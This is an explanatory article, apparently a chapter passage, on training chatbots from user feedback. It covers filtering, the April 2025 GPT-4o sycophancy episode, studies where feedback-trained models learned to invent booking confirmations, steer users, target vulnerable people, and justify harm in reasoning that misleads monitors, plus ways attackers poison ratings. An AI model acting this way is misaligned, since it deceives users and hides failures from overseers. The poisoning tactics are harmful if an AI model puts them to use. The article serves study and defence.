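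### What the model might memorise

A personal detail that gets past the filter may appear in the finetuned model's replies to other people. Setting the loss on the input to zero helps, but the target may repeat the same details. For example, a cover letter written for a user may include the user's name, address and employer.

Repetition adds to the risk. If 20 copies of a record containing an address remain after filtering and the developer trains on the dataset three times, the model is trained on that address 60 times. OpenAI says it removes duplicates, including duplicated personal data, partly to reduce the chance that a model learns about private individuals.

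A developer can measure memorisation by inserting invented phone numbers into some targets before training. If the finetuned model gives those numbers a higher probability than similar numbers that were not in its training data, it has memorised them and may have memorised real details too. The inserted numbers should appear as often as real details do, because a model that memorises a number repeated 60 times may not memorise one that appears once.

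### Harmful requests and downvoted refusals

Liu and colleagues found that users also praise chatbots for going along with improper requests, so praise doesn't show that a reply was appropriate. A safety classifier can remove many of these records. But if it classifies them only by topic, it may also remove a nurse's question about a dangerous dose or a programmer's question about defending against an attack. It should therefore evaluate the request and the reply together. Given only the request, it would discard harmful requests followed by good refusals, which are useful records.

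Downvotes on refusals are the hardest to filter. The user may be objecting to the refusal of a harmless request or may be annoyed that the chatbot wouldn't help with a harmful one, and the downvote alone doesn't show which.

Suppose a developer has 1,000 downvoted refusals, of which 700 were mistaken and 300 were justified. Training on all of them would teach the chatbot to help with some harmful requests, but dropping them would discard 700 fair complaints. A classifier that identifies each kind correctly 90% of the time would keep 630 mistaken refusals and 30 justified ones, so about 95% of the remaining downvotes would be correct.

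Even then, the refusal is the bad reply in all 660 records. Users seldom reward a justified refusal with a thumbs-up or a heart, so few records show refusing as the right choice. The chatbot could learn that refusing is bad in general. Filtering out misleading records doesn't add the missing examples of justified refusals.

Developers can add a separate safety objective by including training records in which a refusal is the better reply, or by using a safety reward in reinforcement learning. Nie and colleagues added safety examples to their SFT data and safety preference pairs to their DPO data. They also routinely asked annotators whether each reply was a mistaken refusal, so that making the model safer didn't simply make it refuse more.

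This requires expert annotation, and the developer has to decide how much weight to give safety. It also may not fully offset the pressure from users. In Han and colleagues' experiment with heart reactions, safety violations rose slightly even with a separate reward for safety.

Another option is to correct the labels. WildReward did this, but its corrections left a mild bias toward refusing. Neither filtering nor relabelling is reliable enough alone, so developers should combine them with a safety objective and test the chatbot on both harmful requests and harmless ones that resemble them.

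### Duplicates

Exact copies are easy to find. To find near-duplicates, developers can compare embeddings, the numerical representations of text that Nie and colleagues used. But prompts with similar embeddings can need different answers. For example, "Delete accounts inactive for over a year" is very similar to "Delete accounts inactive for over a year, except those under legal hold", but answering the second as if it were the first could destroy evidence. Developers should check a sample of the removed records, especially those that differ from the ones kept by a number, a negation or an exception.

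If 500 people complain about the same fault, keeping one record avoids overtraining on it, but the developer should also store the count so that the most widely reported faults get attention first. Developers should compare the labels on duplicates before deleting any, because if users gave the same reply opposite ratings, keeping only the first record hides the disagreement.

### Errors and new wishes

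Users may give opposite ratings out of carelessness, but also because they want different things, know different facts or, in some cases, are trying to manipulate the model. A single user's feedback can seem contradictory too, as when they give a thumbs-up and then ask for changes. Before using that request as a negative label, the developer has to work out whether the user is correcting an error in the reply or asking for something new.

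When a user gets a pasta recipe and then asks for it to be vegan, the request doesn't show that the first answer was wrong. A useful test is whether a competent person with only the information available at the time should have answered differently.

| Follow-up to the recipe | What it shows | How to use it |
|---|---|---|
| "You never say when to add the pasta" | An error | Correct the reply for everyone |
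| "I already told you I'm vegan" | An error, if the user did say so | Correct the reply and keep the earlier message in the input |
| "It should be vegan" | A new wish | Don't label the first reply as bad |
| "I don't like this" | Unclear | Drop it or have a person read the conversation |

The same test separates two complaints about the database command. The user asked for the one-year limit at the start, so the chatbot made an error by leaving it out. Restricting the command to European accounts was a new request.

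Don-Yehiya and colleagues' 2026 study automates a version of this test with a filter that kept 47.9% of negative feedback as valid for all users. The rejected feedback includes comments too vague to act on as well as personal wishes.

The human reviewer agreed with 86.1% of the sampled verdicts, marked 7.3% as wrong, and didn't know the subject well enough to judge the other 6.7%. That is agreement with about 92% of the verdicts the reviewer could judge. But the reviewer could see the model's reasoning, which may have made them more likely to agree. The figures also don't show whether the mistakes were mostly useful complaints that the filter dropped or personal wishes that it kept.

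A developer who finds a new wish has three options. The simplest is **dropping the record**, which suits wishes that depend on information the chatbot can't have. But developers who drop every new wish lose many examples of what people ask for.

**Adding the wish to the prompt** keeps the example and makes the request match the better reply:

```
input:      Give me a vegan pasta recipe.
better:     a vegan recipe
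worse:      the original recipe, with bacon
source:     wish moved from the follow-up into the request
```

Training on this record teaches the chatbot to follow a stated diet. If the input were the original request, the same pair would teach it to give everyone vegan recipes. The developer should document the change to the prompt, since no user wrote the new one and the original reply was a response to the old one.

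**Keeping the wish for that user only** means storing it as a preference that the chatbot reads in later conversations. Don-Yehiya and colleagues suggest that subjective feedback may be useful for personalisation even though it shouldn't guide general training. A stored preference is easier to delete than something a model has learned. But it may reveal a person's health or religion, and it may be wrong, since someone who asks for vegan recipes may be cooking for a guest, so the chatbot could ask before saving it.

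Developers can still learn something general from personal wishes when many people share them. If a third of the people who ask for pasta recipes then ask for a vegan version, the chatbot might do better to mention a vegan substitute. Developers can spot such patterns only if they count the new wishes before discarding them.

### Length, emoji and other shortcuts

If the better replies in a dataset are usually longer or have more emoji, a model may learn to add words and emoji instead of improving its answers, even if every label is accurate.

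Nie and colleagues filtered preference pairs by how much the two replies differed in length and number of emoji. This makes it harder for a reward model to score replies by those features alone. But it can also remove pairs in which the feature was the problem, such as when a user answered a rambling reply with "shorter, please". A strict limit on length differences would also remove the pair with the corrected database command, which is much longer than the faulty one because the missing condition adds a line.

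Balancing the data is another way to weaken the pattern. Suppose the longer reply is better in 700 of 1,000 pairs and the shorter one in 300. Randomly dropping 400 of the 700 leaves 300 of each, so length no longer predicts which reply is better. This discards 40% of the data, and if users had good reasons to want longer replies, it also hides that preference. Developers should therefore read some of the pairs before deciding whether the pattern is a shortcut or a real preference.

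Nie and colleagues also measured features such as reply length, emoji count and stock phrases like "I feel like". They compared these features between preferred and rejected replies, and between the candidates that their reward model accepted and rejected for SFT. They also tracked them in the chatbot's replies after SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning. If a phrase suddenly becomes common after one of those stages, the developer knows which data or reward to examine.

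## When users reward flattery or deception

A record that passes every filter can still train a chatbot to behave badly, because people sometimes sincerely like a bad reply. Suppose a user asks a chatbot to book two seats on Friday's 9:15 train. The chatbot checks the booking system, which the user can't see, and finds that the train is full. The user may be disappointed and click thumbs-down if the chatbot reports this, but will probably click thumbs-up if it invents a confirmation.

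```
input:      Book two seats on Friday's 9:15 train.
            (booking system: no seats available)
reply:      No seats are available on the 9:15.
            The 10:40 still has some.
label:      bad
source:     thumbs-down
```

```
input:      Book two seats on Friday's 9:15 train.
            (booking system: no seats available)
reply:      Done! Your two seats on the 9:15 are booked.
label:      good
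source:     thumbs-up
```

Training on these records with KTO would make the model less likely to give the true reply and more likely to give the false one. Neither user was careless or dishonest, and each record looks harmless until someone compares its reply with the booking system's answer.

Sincere ratings can mislead for several reasons. People like agreement, so a user may upvote praise for a weak business plan even though nothing about the reply is hidden. Users also rate replies before the consequences appear, and the harm from bad pension advice can take twenty years to show. Finally, they can't see everything the chatbot did, which is why Kongsilp's simulated customers thanked service agents for work that had failed.

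The remedy depends on why the user rewarded flattery or deception. The train passenger will discover the truth on Friday and would then change the rating, but someone who enjoys praise may still like it even when they know all the facts.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. Users soon complained that the model flattered them absurdly. On Sunday 27 April, OpenAI changed the system prompt to limit the problem, and on Monday it began restoring an earlier version of the model. The restoration took about 24 hours.

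OpenAI published two explanations. The first, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributed the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback. The second, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), gave more detail and described the problem as wider than flattery, since the model had also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

In reinforcement learning, OpenAI combines rewards for qualities such as correctness, helpfulness and safety. The April update added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks in ChatGPT. OpenAI still thought this signal was often useful, because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. But it believed the update's changes had together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

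For example, suppose the primary reward is higher for an honest reply than for a flattering one, but two new rewards are higher for the flattering reply.

| Reward | Honest reply | Flattering reply |
|---|---|---|
| Primary reward | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| Each new reward | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| Total with 80% primary, 20% from one new reward | 0.70 | 0.62 |
| Total with 60% primary, 20% from each new reward | 0.60 | 0.64 |

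Either new reward could pass a test on its own, because the honest reply would still score higher. When both are used together, the flattering reply scores higher, even though nobody changed the primary reward.

OpenAI's real update combined more varied changes, including better use of feedback, memory and fresher data. OpenAI said each had looked beneficial on its own but might have contributed to the sycophancy when combined with the others. It didn't report a version trained without the thumbs reward, so the episode doesn't show how much of the flattery came from that reward. It's also unclear how new the signal was, because OpenAI's first explanation described thumbs ratings as a regular part of how it shapes its models.

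Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees for a New York Times investigation, *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality*. They reported that OpenAI's teams examined the update and concluded that its training had given too much weight to exchanges that users liked. This diagnosis puts more of the blame on feedback and is more specific than the one OpenAI published, but the article doesn't describe an experiment that isolated the cause either.

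### Why the tests didn't stop the launch

| Check before launch | Result | Why it wasn't enough |
|---|---|---|
| Offline tests on fixed prompts | Generally good | None of the tests required for launch measured sycophancy |
| Expert testers | Some felt that the behaviour was slightly off | OpenAI gave more weight to the other results |
| A/B test with a small share of users | Users seemed to like the new version | The measures didn't show flattery in enough detail |

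The A/B test was a poor check on training that had rewarded user approval. OpenAI judges such tests partly by thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side choices and usage, so a model that had learned to get thumbs-up ratings would tend to look successful.

According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, people who received the new version were also more likely to come back every day. They report that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had noticed the excessive validation and created a chat channel to discuss sycophancy. OpenAI gives a milder account, in which its hands-on testing hadn't explicitly flagged sycophancy and some testers were more concerned about tone and style. In both accounts, the company launched the update because users' reactions were positive.

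The rollback didn't fully fix the problem. OpenAI described the restored model as more balanced, but Hill and Valentino-DeVries note that chief executive Sam Altman had called the last couple of updates too sycophantic, and the restored model was one of them. OpenAI kept it because going back further would have lost improvements in maths, science and coding.

OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its launch process and to treat personality, reliability and deception as possible reasons to block a launch, even when A/B results look good. It also planned to give hands-on testing more weight, let volunteers try some updates early and explain known limitations when it released a model. In its first explanation, OpenAI had promised to weigh long-term satisfaction heavily when using feedback, but it did not promise in either explanation to stop training on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

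### What OpenAI reported later

In *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (August 2025), OpenAI said it had changed how it used feedback but did not describe the change. It said it was also working to measure whether ChatGPT was useful over the long term, not only whether people liked an answer in the moment.

OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), published three days later, describes how OpenAI scored replies for sycophancy on conversations resembling real use and used that score as a reward in training. On OpenAI's offline test, where lower is better, GPT-4o scored 0.145, the standard GPT-5 model 0.052 and the version that reasons before answering 0.040. In early A/B tests, the standard model gave sycophantic replies less often than GPT-4o did, by 69% among free users and 75% among paying users.

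The live results are more informative than the offline score because they come from real conversations rather than prompts chosen to resemble them. But OpenAI measured both itself, and a model trained to avoid responses that one grader labels sycophantic may still flatter in ways the grader misses. The commentary *GPT-5s Are Alive* raises this objection but also calls the reduction in obvious flattery a large improvement.

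User reactions still trained part of GPT-5. OpenAI says the router, which chooses a model for each request, learns from signals that include users' preferences and their decisions to switch models. In October 2025, OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* reported that work with more than 170 mental health experts had reduced unsatisfactory replies in sensitive conversations by 65–80%. That work addressed distress, which overlaps with sycophancy but isn't the same problem.

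Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that some users disliked the less flattering GPT-5 and found it colder. They also report that in October the head of ChatGPT told staff that the safer version wasn't connecting with users, and that an attached memo set a goal of raising daily active users by 5% by the end of the year. OpenAI also let customers choose a personality, such as "friendly" or "candid". This can satisfy people who want warmth without imposing it on everyone, but it doesn't settle how the friendly version should respond to a mistaken belief.

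### A controlled study of training on approval

The GPT-4o update changed too many things at once to show what user ratings would teach by themselves. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, studied that question with simulated users. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, an 8-billion-parameter model that had already received safety training, and repeated the following cycle:

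1. The current chatbot replies to a new sample of prompts.
2. A language model playing the user rates each reply from 1 to 10. The researchers average the possible ratings according to the probability the model gives each one.
3. The highest-rated sixteenth of the conversations become good examples, as if they had received a thumbs-up, and the lowest-rated sixteenth become bad ones.
4. KTO trains the chatbot on both groups, and the next cycle uses the new version.

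The researchers stopped training when ratings no longer rose and evaluated the highest-rated version, because a developer would probably release that one. The prompts came from about 128,000 opening situations that another model wrote for four settings.

| Setting | What the simulated user rewards | What the chatbot learned |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy-like conversations | Support for a harmful habit, such as gambling or theft | To encourage the habit and even advise on it |
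| Booking assistance, with a tool that always fails | Not hearing about an error | To claim success, ignore the failure or talk the user out of booking |
| Advice on a risky choice | Later replies, if the choice led to a good experience | To leave out the drawbacks, so that more users took the risk |
| Political questions | Agreement with the user's views | To agree strongly, even with extreme views |

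The harmful behaviour appeared within a few cycles. In one conversation, a simulated pharmacist with a lottery habit considered taking medicine from work and selling it. The trained chatbot called the plan clever and gave advice on avoiding detection.

The booking results closely match the invented train example. The simulated users couldn't see the tool's error, so they gave false confirmations good ratings. The chatbot also learned less direct tactics, such as asking whether the user really wanted to visit New York in this weather.

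In early experiments, the researchers used SFT instead of KTO, finetuning on only the highest-rated conversations, and got similar results, although training was slower and less reliable. Gemma 2 models with 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters also became more harmful after training on simulated approval. A developer therefore can't avoid the problem just by dropping the replies labeled bad and finetuning only on well-liked ones.

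### Targeting a small group

In the main experiment, every simulated user gave ratings that the chatbot could exploit. This is implausible for therapy-like conversations, where many people would value being told a difficult truth. Williams and colleagues therefore mixed in users who rewarded sound advice. Each conversation included a short user profile, which described vulnerable users as gullible or dependent on the chatbot and the others as independent.

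Even when only 2% of users were vulnerable, the chatbot learned to encourage their harmful habits while giving everyone else appropriate advice. The way examples were selected helps explain how so few users could have so much influence. Only the top sixteenth of conversations, or 6.25%, became good examples, so if all the vulnerable users' conversations were selected, they would make up 32% of those examples. Thumbs-up ratings from real users could concentrate influence in a similar way, because delighted users are more likely to click.

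The profiles might have made targeting too easy, so the researchers tried other clues in populations where half the users were vulnerable. When the profiles differed only in whether the user's favourite colour was red or blue, the chatbot learned to target the vulnerable users even faster. It could also use subtle differences in how people wrote, if it had two turns instead of one.

Finally, the researchers gave both groups identical openings, so the chatbot could tell them apart only from the conversation that followed. It targeted vulnerable users less accurately, behaving harmfully in 75% of conversations with them and 20% of conversations with the others. Poor targeting can also expose people to harmful behaviour that their ratings never encouraged, so it doesn't necessarily make a chatbot safer.

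An average can easily hide such targeting. In the population with 2% vulnerable users, a random sample of 1,000 conversations would include only about 20 with those users. The chatbot trained on that population's feedback scored about the same on public tests for sycophancy and toxicity as it had before training. Even chatbots trained entirely on exploitable ratings often showed no clear change on those tests.

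Asking the chatbot to reason before replying didn't solve the problem. In its written reasoning, the chatbot almost always justified the harmful advice as good for the user. A developer monitoring that reasoning might therefore find concern for the user's well-being instead of a plan to win approval.

### Safety data and filters that backfired

Williams and colleagues added examples from two public safety datasets to every training cycle. In the therapy setting, this did little to reduce the harmful behaviour, even when safety examples made up 75% of the data. But it improved the chatbot's scores on the public tests, so a developer could have wrongly concluded that the chatbot was safer.

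They also used GPT-4o-mini to remove conversations in which the chatbot had behaved harmfully. They tried a general instruction, a set of written principles and a five-point scale of harm. In another version, they used the rejected conversations as bad examples instead of discarding them. Filtering often reduced the harm, but no version was consistently best.

In the booking setting, filtering stopped the chatbot from learning to claim that failed bookings had succeeded, but the chatbot learned to steer people away from booking instead. In the train example, it might ask whether the user really wanted to travel so early. That question looks considerate unless the reader connects it with the failed booking, and it's harder to prove wrong than a false confirmation.

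The filters failed for different reasons in different settings. In booking assistance and risky advice, GPT-4o-mini missed many of the subtler tactics. In therapy-like and political conversations, it recognised most of the harmful replies, but training on the borderline ones that remained still made the chatbot behave harmfully. For example, if the filter removes every reply that openly encourages gambling, the highest-rated replies left may be the ones that come closest to encouraging it.

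### How realistic the simulated users were

The experiment made approval easy to exploit. The booking tool failed every time, and in the published example its error message also included an instruction not to suggest buying tickets. In the risky-advice setting, users who made the harmful choice had a good experience, which the researchers acknowledge is unrealistic. The researchers trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct and also used it to simulate the user in three of the four settings.

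Williams and colleagues reply that they wanted to show such behaviour can emerge, not to estimate how often it does. They argue that the results matter even if only a small minority of real users give exploitable ratings. An experiment on real people would be expensive and ethically difficult, and they point instead to a study by Wen and colleagues in which models trained on feedback learned to mislead human evaluators.

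The argument about minorities is convincing for the therapy setting, where the researchers tested it. The argument isn't needed for booking assistance, since no user can see the hidden error. It is weakest for risky advice, because the experiment doesn't show that the chatbot could identify the few people who would enjoy a harmful choice and then give a good rating.

The chatbot in the main experiments was also trained only to raise users' ratings, while commercial models are usually trained on other rewards too. The experiments are therefore more reliable evidence of the direction in which approval can push a model than of how far it would push a deployed chatbot.

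### Ratings from real users

A more recent study, *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), used an automated, privacy-preserving tool to analyse 1.5 million conversations with Claude, Anthropic's chatbot. It looked for three risks: that the user would form false beliefs, hand moral judgments to the chatbot or let it make personal decisions that should reflect the user's own values.

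Severe cases were rare. The most common, a severe risk of false beliefs, occurred in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. But in a separate set of conversations that users had submitted with feedback, those with a moderate or severe risk had a higher thumbs-up rate than the baseline. This held for all three kinds of risk.

An early rating can be wrong because the user hasn't yet seen the consequences of the response. In the qualitative results, some users later regretted sending personal messages that Claude had drafted, with comments such as "it wasn't me". A thumbs-up on the draft would have recorded only their initial satisfaction.

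The study doesn't show that training on thumbs ratings caused these replies. People who submit feedback may differ from other users, and the researchers acknowledge that some people may want to defer to a chatbot. Williams and colleagues had to assume in their simulation that real people sometimes favour replies that may harm them, and the study does support that assumption.

About one conversation in 300 showed signs of severe vulnerability. That is less than the one in 50 in the simulation, and a vulnerable person doesn't necessarily give exploitable ratings. Williams and colleagues saw little sign that targeting weakened as the group became smaller, but they didn't establish that targeting would still occur at one in 300.

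Sharma and colleagues also tested a reward model trained to give higher scores to helpful, honest and harmless replies. On artificial prompts, it sometimes scored the riskier reply higher and didn't reliably discourage the three risks. Like the safety reward in Han and colleagues' experiment, such a model may not fully offset the pressure from users' ratings.

### Sycophancy from other sources

User feedback isn't the only source of sycophancy. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) measured sycophancy at each stage of training in three open models. One test checked whether a model abandoned a correct answer when the user objected. The others measured whether models agreed with users' opinions and protected users' self-image when giving advice. The table shows the percentage of sycophantic replies after SFT and after the next stage, training on preference data.

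| Test | SmolLM3 3B | OLMo 3 7B | Tülu 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abandons a correct answer | 53.4 → 48.0 | 60.5 → 63.8 | 50.9 → 45.1 |
| Agrees with an opinion | 91.8 → 91.8 | 79.6 → 81.8 | 84.8 → 92.0 |
| Protects self-image | 76.6 → 74.2 | 83.9 → 87.9 | 74.5 → 73.7 |

Preference training increased sycophancy in four of the nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 percentage points. Most of the sycophancy was already there after SFT. This is good evidence against blaming preference training for sycophancy in general.

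This result is weaker evidence about ratings from a live product, because these models learned from prepared preference datasets rather than from their own users' clicks. It also gives developers a reason to check SFT data carefully, since a model fine-tuned on replies that users praised can learn flattery before preference training begins.

A friendlier tone may come with more errors. Han and colleagues' heart-trained chatbot became more cheerful, and *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025) tested the effect of training for warmth directly. Warm models were 7.6 percentage points more likely to answer incorrectly on the original questions, and 11.0 points more likely when the user stated a belief. A developer who rewards warmth therefore needs to check accuracy separately, especially when users state their beliefs.

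Some users dislike flattery. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) describes users who noticed it, stopped conversing with the chatbot and used it only for practical tasks. If such users also stop rating conversations, a growing share of the feedback will come from people who don't mind flattery.

### Measuring satisfaction over a longer period

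OpenAI's promise to give more weight to long-term satisfaction addresses ratings that users later regret. A developer could ask a random sample of users several weeks after a conversation whether the advice helped. In an A/B test, their answers would show which model version served people better. The answers would be less useful for creating training records, because someone who regrets a decision may not know which of the chatbot's replies influenced it.

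The developer also has to avoid treating continued use as evidence of satisfaction. OpenAI said in August 2025 that it pays attention to whether people return daily, weekly or monthly, because returning shows that ChatGPT is useful enough. But the sycophantic April update, which OpenAI had to withdraw, had also increased daily returns in its A/B test.

Hill and Valentino-DeVries describe a month-long study by OpenAI and MIT of 981 people. On average, those who used ChatGPT most had the worst mental and social outcomes. This doesn't show that ChatGPT caused these outcomes, since lonely or distressed people may use a chatbot more.

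Even if a company removes engagement from the training reward, it may still select for engagement when choosing which model to release. *A/B Testing Could Lead LLMs to Retain Users* argues that repeated A/B tests can favour models that keep users, even if the models weren't directly trained to do so. In April 2025, OpenAI narrowed many candidate models to a handful and then favoured the one that performed best with users. This resembles best-of-N sampling, but the selection is among models instead of replies.

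### Adding separate rewards for honesty

A separate reward, such as GPT-5's sycophancy score, can identify a fault that users like. To address hidden failures, OpenAI gave its reasoning model tasks it couldn't complete, including some with broken tools, and rewarded it for admitting that it couldn't complete them.

OpenAI reports the share of replies that misrepresented what had happened:

| Test | OpenAI o3 | GPT-5, reasoning version |
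|---|---|---|
| Broken browsing tools | 61% | 11% |
| Coding tasks | 47% | 17% |
| Questions about a missing image | 87% | 9% |

The two models differ in many ways, so the new reward may not explain the whole improvement. But this approach deals directly with the train example, because the developer knows that the booking failed and can reward the chatbot for saying so, whatever the user would have clicked.

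How the developer combines the rewards also matters. If the developer adds the scores for honesty and approval, enough approval can outweigh a false statement, as in the invented example of the diluted reward. A stricter rule would first reject any reply that contradicts the booking system and then use approval to choose among the rest. The chatbot could still learn to offer the 10:40 train politely, but it couldn't get a higher score by inventing seats.

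Such a rule works well for a booking but less well for a judgment about a business plan, where no log contains the correct answer. It also wouldn't catch a chatbot that talks the user out of travelling without making a false statement. To prevent that, the developer would need to reward the chatbot for reporting the failed booking, as well as penalising false claims.

### Waiting for the outcome

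The booking company could ask on Friday whether the user got their seats and attach the answer to the chatbot's original reply. The false confirmation would then get a negative label. But many people wouldn't answer, and some outcomes take years to appear, by which time the developer may have replaced the model.

*RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) simulates the outcome instead. In the main experiment, a chatbot helps a customer choose among three products. The chatbot can see all the products' features, while the customer has to rely on its advice. After the customer decides, a language model simulates what happens next, and a simulated evaluator takes that outcome into account when comparing two interactions.

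The researchers measured the customer's real benefit separately from their satisfaction. Buying nothing scored 0, and buying a product that lacked a required feature scored −1. For a suitable product, the score was the price of the cheapest suitable option divided by the price paid. A customer who paid $800 for a suitable product when the cheapest one cost $600 would score 0.75.

When Llama-2-7B learned from immediate ratings, satisfaction rose during training while the real benefit fell below zero. In one example, a customer wanted a television with 8K resolution, but none of the three available had it. The chatbot trained on immediate ratings claimed that two of them did. The version trained on ratings made after the simulated outcome told the truth. Training on these later ratings improved both satisfaction and real benefit.

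The simulator's predictions can be imperfect, but they must not depend on the chatbot's claims. Otherwise, a false promise of 8K could also appear in the simulated result. If the predictions are independent of the claims, the chatbot gains nothing by making the customer too optimistic.

Liang and colleagues got similar results for restaurant recommendations and course advice, and a study with human participants also found that people actually benefited more and were more satisfied. But these tasks had a table of correct facts. Simulating whether someone will regret leaving a partner would require guesses about their life that nobody can easily check. For such advice, delayed ratings from real people would take longer to collect but be more trustworthy.

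### Asking about accuracy separately

A single thumb combines whether the user liked a reply with whether they believed it. A form could ask both questions and include "I can't tell" as an answer about accuracy. The developer could then treat the four combinations differently:

| | User liked it | User disliked it |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate | Use as a good example | Keep the facts and improve the explanation or alternatives |
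| Inaccurate | Don't use as a good example | Correct it or use it as a bad example |

The accurate but disliked reply about the full train is the most useful case. The developer could rewrite the reply to put the next available train first, but shouldn't train the chatbot to stop telling users when a train is full.

The same distinction applies to emotional conversations. *Position* (2026), which argues that developers should optimise models for users' well-being, warns that rewarding affirmation can lead models to confuse empathy with endorsing a belief. A chatbot can acknowledge that someone is frightened without agreeing that their neighbours are spying on them. Asking users about support and accuracy separately would let them rate a reply as supportive without appearing to confirm that it is accurate.

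Users still can't judge facts they can't see. The person with the false train confirmation might sincerely mark it as accurate, so the developer should check the booking system instead. Someone with a mistaken belief may also rate a reply that agrees with it as accurate. For questions of fact, the developer could therefore ask the user whether the reply was helpful and an independent expert whether it was true.

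## Malicious users and poisoned feedback

Users who reward flattery usually rate sincerely, but other users give ratings that don't reflect what they think of the reply. A developer who trains on user feedback lets both groups contribute to the training set. Anyone who can chat and rate replies can submit insincere ratings, often with only a free account.

Suppose three users click thumbs-up on the database command that deletes every inactive account. Their clicks look identical in the log, but they clicked for different reasons. The first user was careless and didn't read the command. The second is a troll who upvotes bad replies and downvotes good ones for fun. The third is an attacker who rates most replies honestly but wants the chatbot to give other people this command.

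Careless users make different kinds of errors, which partly cancel out. Trolls consistently give wrong ratings, but they spread them over many subjects, where honest users usually outnumber them. An attacker can concentrate on a subject that hardly anyone else rates. Thirty hostile votes are only 3% of the total on the capital of France if honest users cast 1,000, but they are 86% of the total on a little-known medicine with five honest votes.

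Even careless votes can distort a ranking of chatbots. Zhao, Rush and Goyal (2024), in *Challenges in Trustworthy Human Evaluation of Chatbots*, used 55,000 votes from Chatbot Arena, a website that ranks language models by users' choices between two responses. When they replaced 10% of the votes with random ones, two of the three models they followed moved five places in the ranking. When 10% of the votes deliberately favoured one of these models, it rose by at least four places.

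### Trolls and BlenderBot 3

Around the time Meta opened BlenderBot 3 to the public, *Learning from data in the mixed adversarial non-adversarial case* (Ju, Xu and colleagues, 2022) studied how to learn from a mixture of helpful and hostile users. It introduced a benchmark called SafetyMix, built from messages that crowdworkers had labelled safe or unsafe. The task was to train a classifier on 200 of these messages, split among simulated users with about ten each.

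Half the users were helpers, who labelled every message correctly. In the main test, the other half were trolls who gave the wrong label 80% of the time, so about 40% of all labels were wrong. Other tests replaced the trolls with careless users, who often labelled at random, or with "gaslight trolls", who submitted nothing but subtly unsafe messages and labelled them all safe.

To find suspicious labels, the researchers divided the data into parts. For each part, they trained a model on all the others and compared its predictions with the users' labels. One method dropped each label that disagreed with the prediction. Another dropped all the data from users whose labels disagreed too often, and a third did both. A fourth used a trust score that combined the two kinds of evidence. The table shows the final classifier's error rate on correctly labelled messages.

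| Method | Helpers only | Careless users | Trolls | Gaslight trolls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filtering | 4% | 16% | 31% | 21% |
| Drop suspicious labels | 5% | 8% | 19% | 31% |
| Drop suspicious users | 6% | 13% | 23% | 38% |
| Drop both | 5% | 8% | 12% | 28% |
| Trust score | 4% | 9% | 15% | 30% |
| Perfect removal of bad data | 4% | 6% | 8% | 5% |

The two methods that combined a user's record with the evidence about each label worked best against ordinary trolls. Judging users alone worked less well than judging single labels, because it discarded even a troll's correct labels, and all of a helper's labels whenever it misjudged the helper. Even with the best method, only 54% of the examples removed were ones it was meant to find.

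All four methods made the classifier worse when the data came from gaslight trolls. Ju and colleagues suggest this is partly because the data contained no correctly labelled messages of that kind, so the checking model could not learn the right answer.

The researchers also tried the trust score on 527 messages from BlenderBot 3's public users that crowdworkers had judged good or bad. Methods that considered a user's other messages identified bad ones more accurately than methods that judged each message alone. Shuster and colleagues therefore planned to use user-level methods to filter the chatbot's future training data. However, the test did not measure how well the score recognised false ratings.

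Xu and colleagues later applied user-level removal to the thumbs ratings themselves, which raised a reward model's accuracy only from 80.7% to 82.0%. A reward model trained on crowdworkers' labels reached 88.8% with about a quarter as many examples, although it had an advantage because crowdworkers had also labelled the test set.

One likely reason for the small gain is that real users rate few replies. Conversations with any ratings had only two or three on average, compared with about ten labels per user in SafetyMix. Hostile users also gave a lot of genuine feedback. About 30% of users tried to provoke the chatbot or sent it toxic messages, but in their conversations crowdworkers approved of 81% of the replies that users liked and only 36% of those they marked off topic. Excluding everyone who insulted the chatbot would therefore remove many honest ratings.

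### How a trust score works

The trust score that Ju and colleagues tested is a weighted average:

```
score = α × trust in this rating
        + (1 − α) × average trust in the user's other ratings
```

Trust in a rating is the probability the checking model assigns to the user's label. The setting α controls how much the single rating counts. In an invented example, α is 0.5 and the developer drops ratings that score below 0.5. Two users each give a thumbs-up that, according to the checking model, is 40% likely to be right.

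| User | This rating | Other ratings | Average of the others | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.40 | 0.90, 0.80, 0.90 | 0.87 | 0.63 |
| B | 0.40 | 0.30, 0.10, 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.30 |

A filter that checked each rating on its own would drop both. Using the trust score keeps User A's rating, because A is usually right and may have noticed something the checking model missed.

A new account has no other ratings, so the developer must assume an average. If the assumed average is 0.7, the same thumbs-up scores 0.55 and passes, so a troll can regain trust by opening another account. If it is 0.5, the thumbs-up scores 0.45 and fails, and many ratings from honest newcomers will too.

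Patient attackers are harder to stop. Someone who rates ordinary replies honestly for a few weeks could build up an average trust of 0.9. A false rating with a trust of only 0.2 would then score 0.55 and pass.

An honest expert can have a record like User B's. For example, a nurse might keep downvoting an outdated dose that the checking model considers correct.

Some methods reverse unreliable ratings instead of dropping them. *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip* (2026) describes a trust value for each rater that can be positive, zero or negative. Flipping the labels of a troll who is wrong 80% of the time makes them as accurate as labels from someone who is right 80% of the time. But flipping the nurse's ratings would be worse than ignoring them, because it would train the model to recommend the outdated dose. A single trust value also doesn't suit an attacker who rates honestly on every subject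 but one.

### When one user's votes reach everyone

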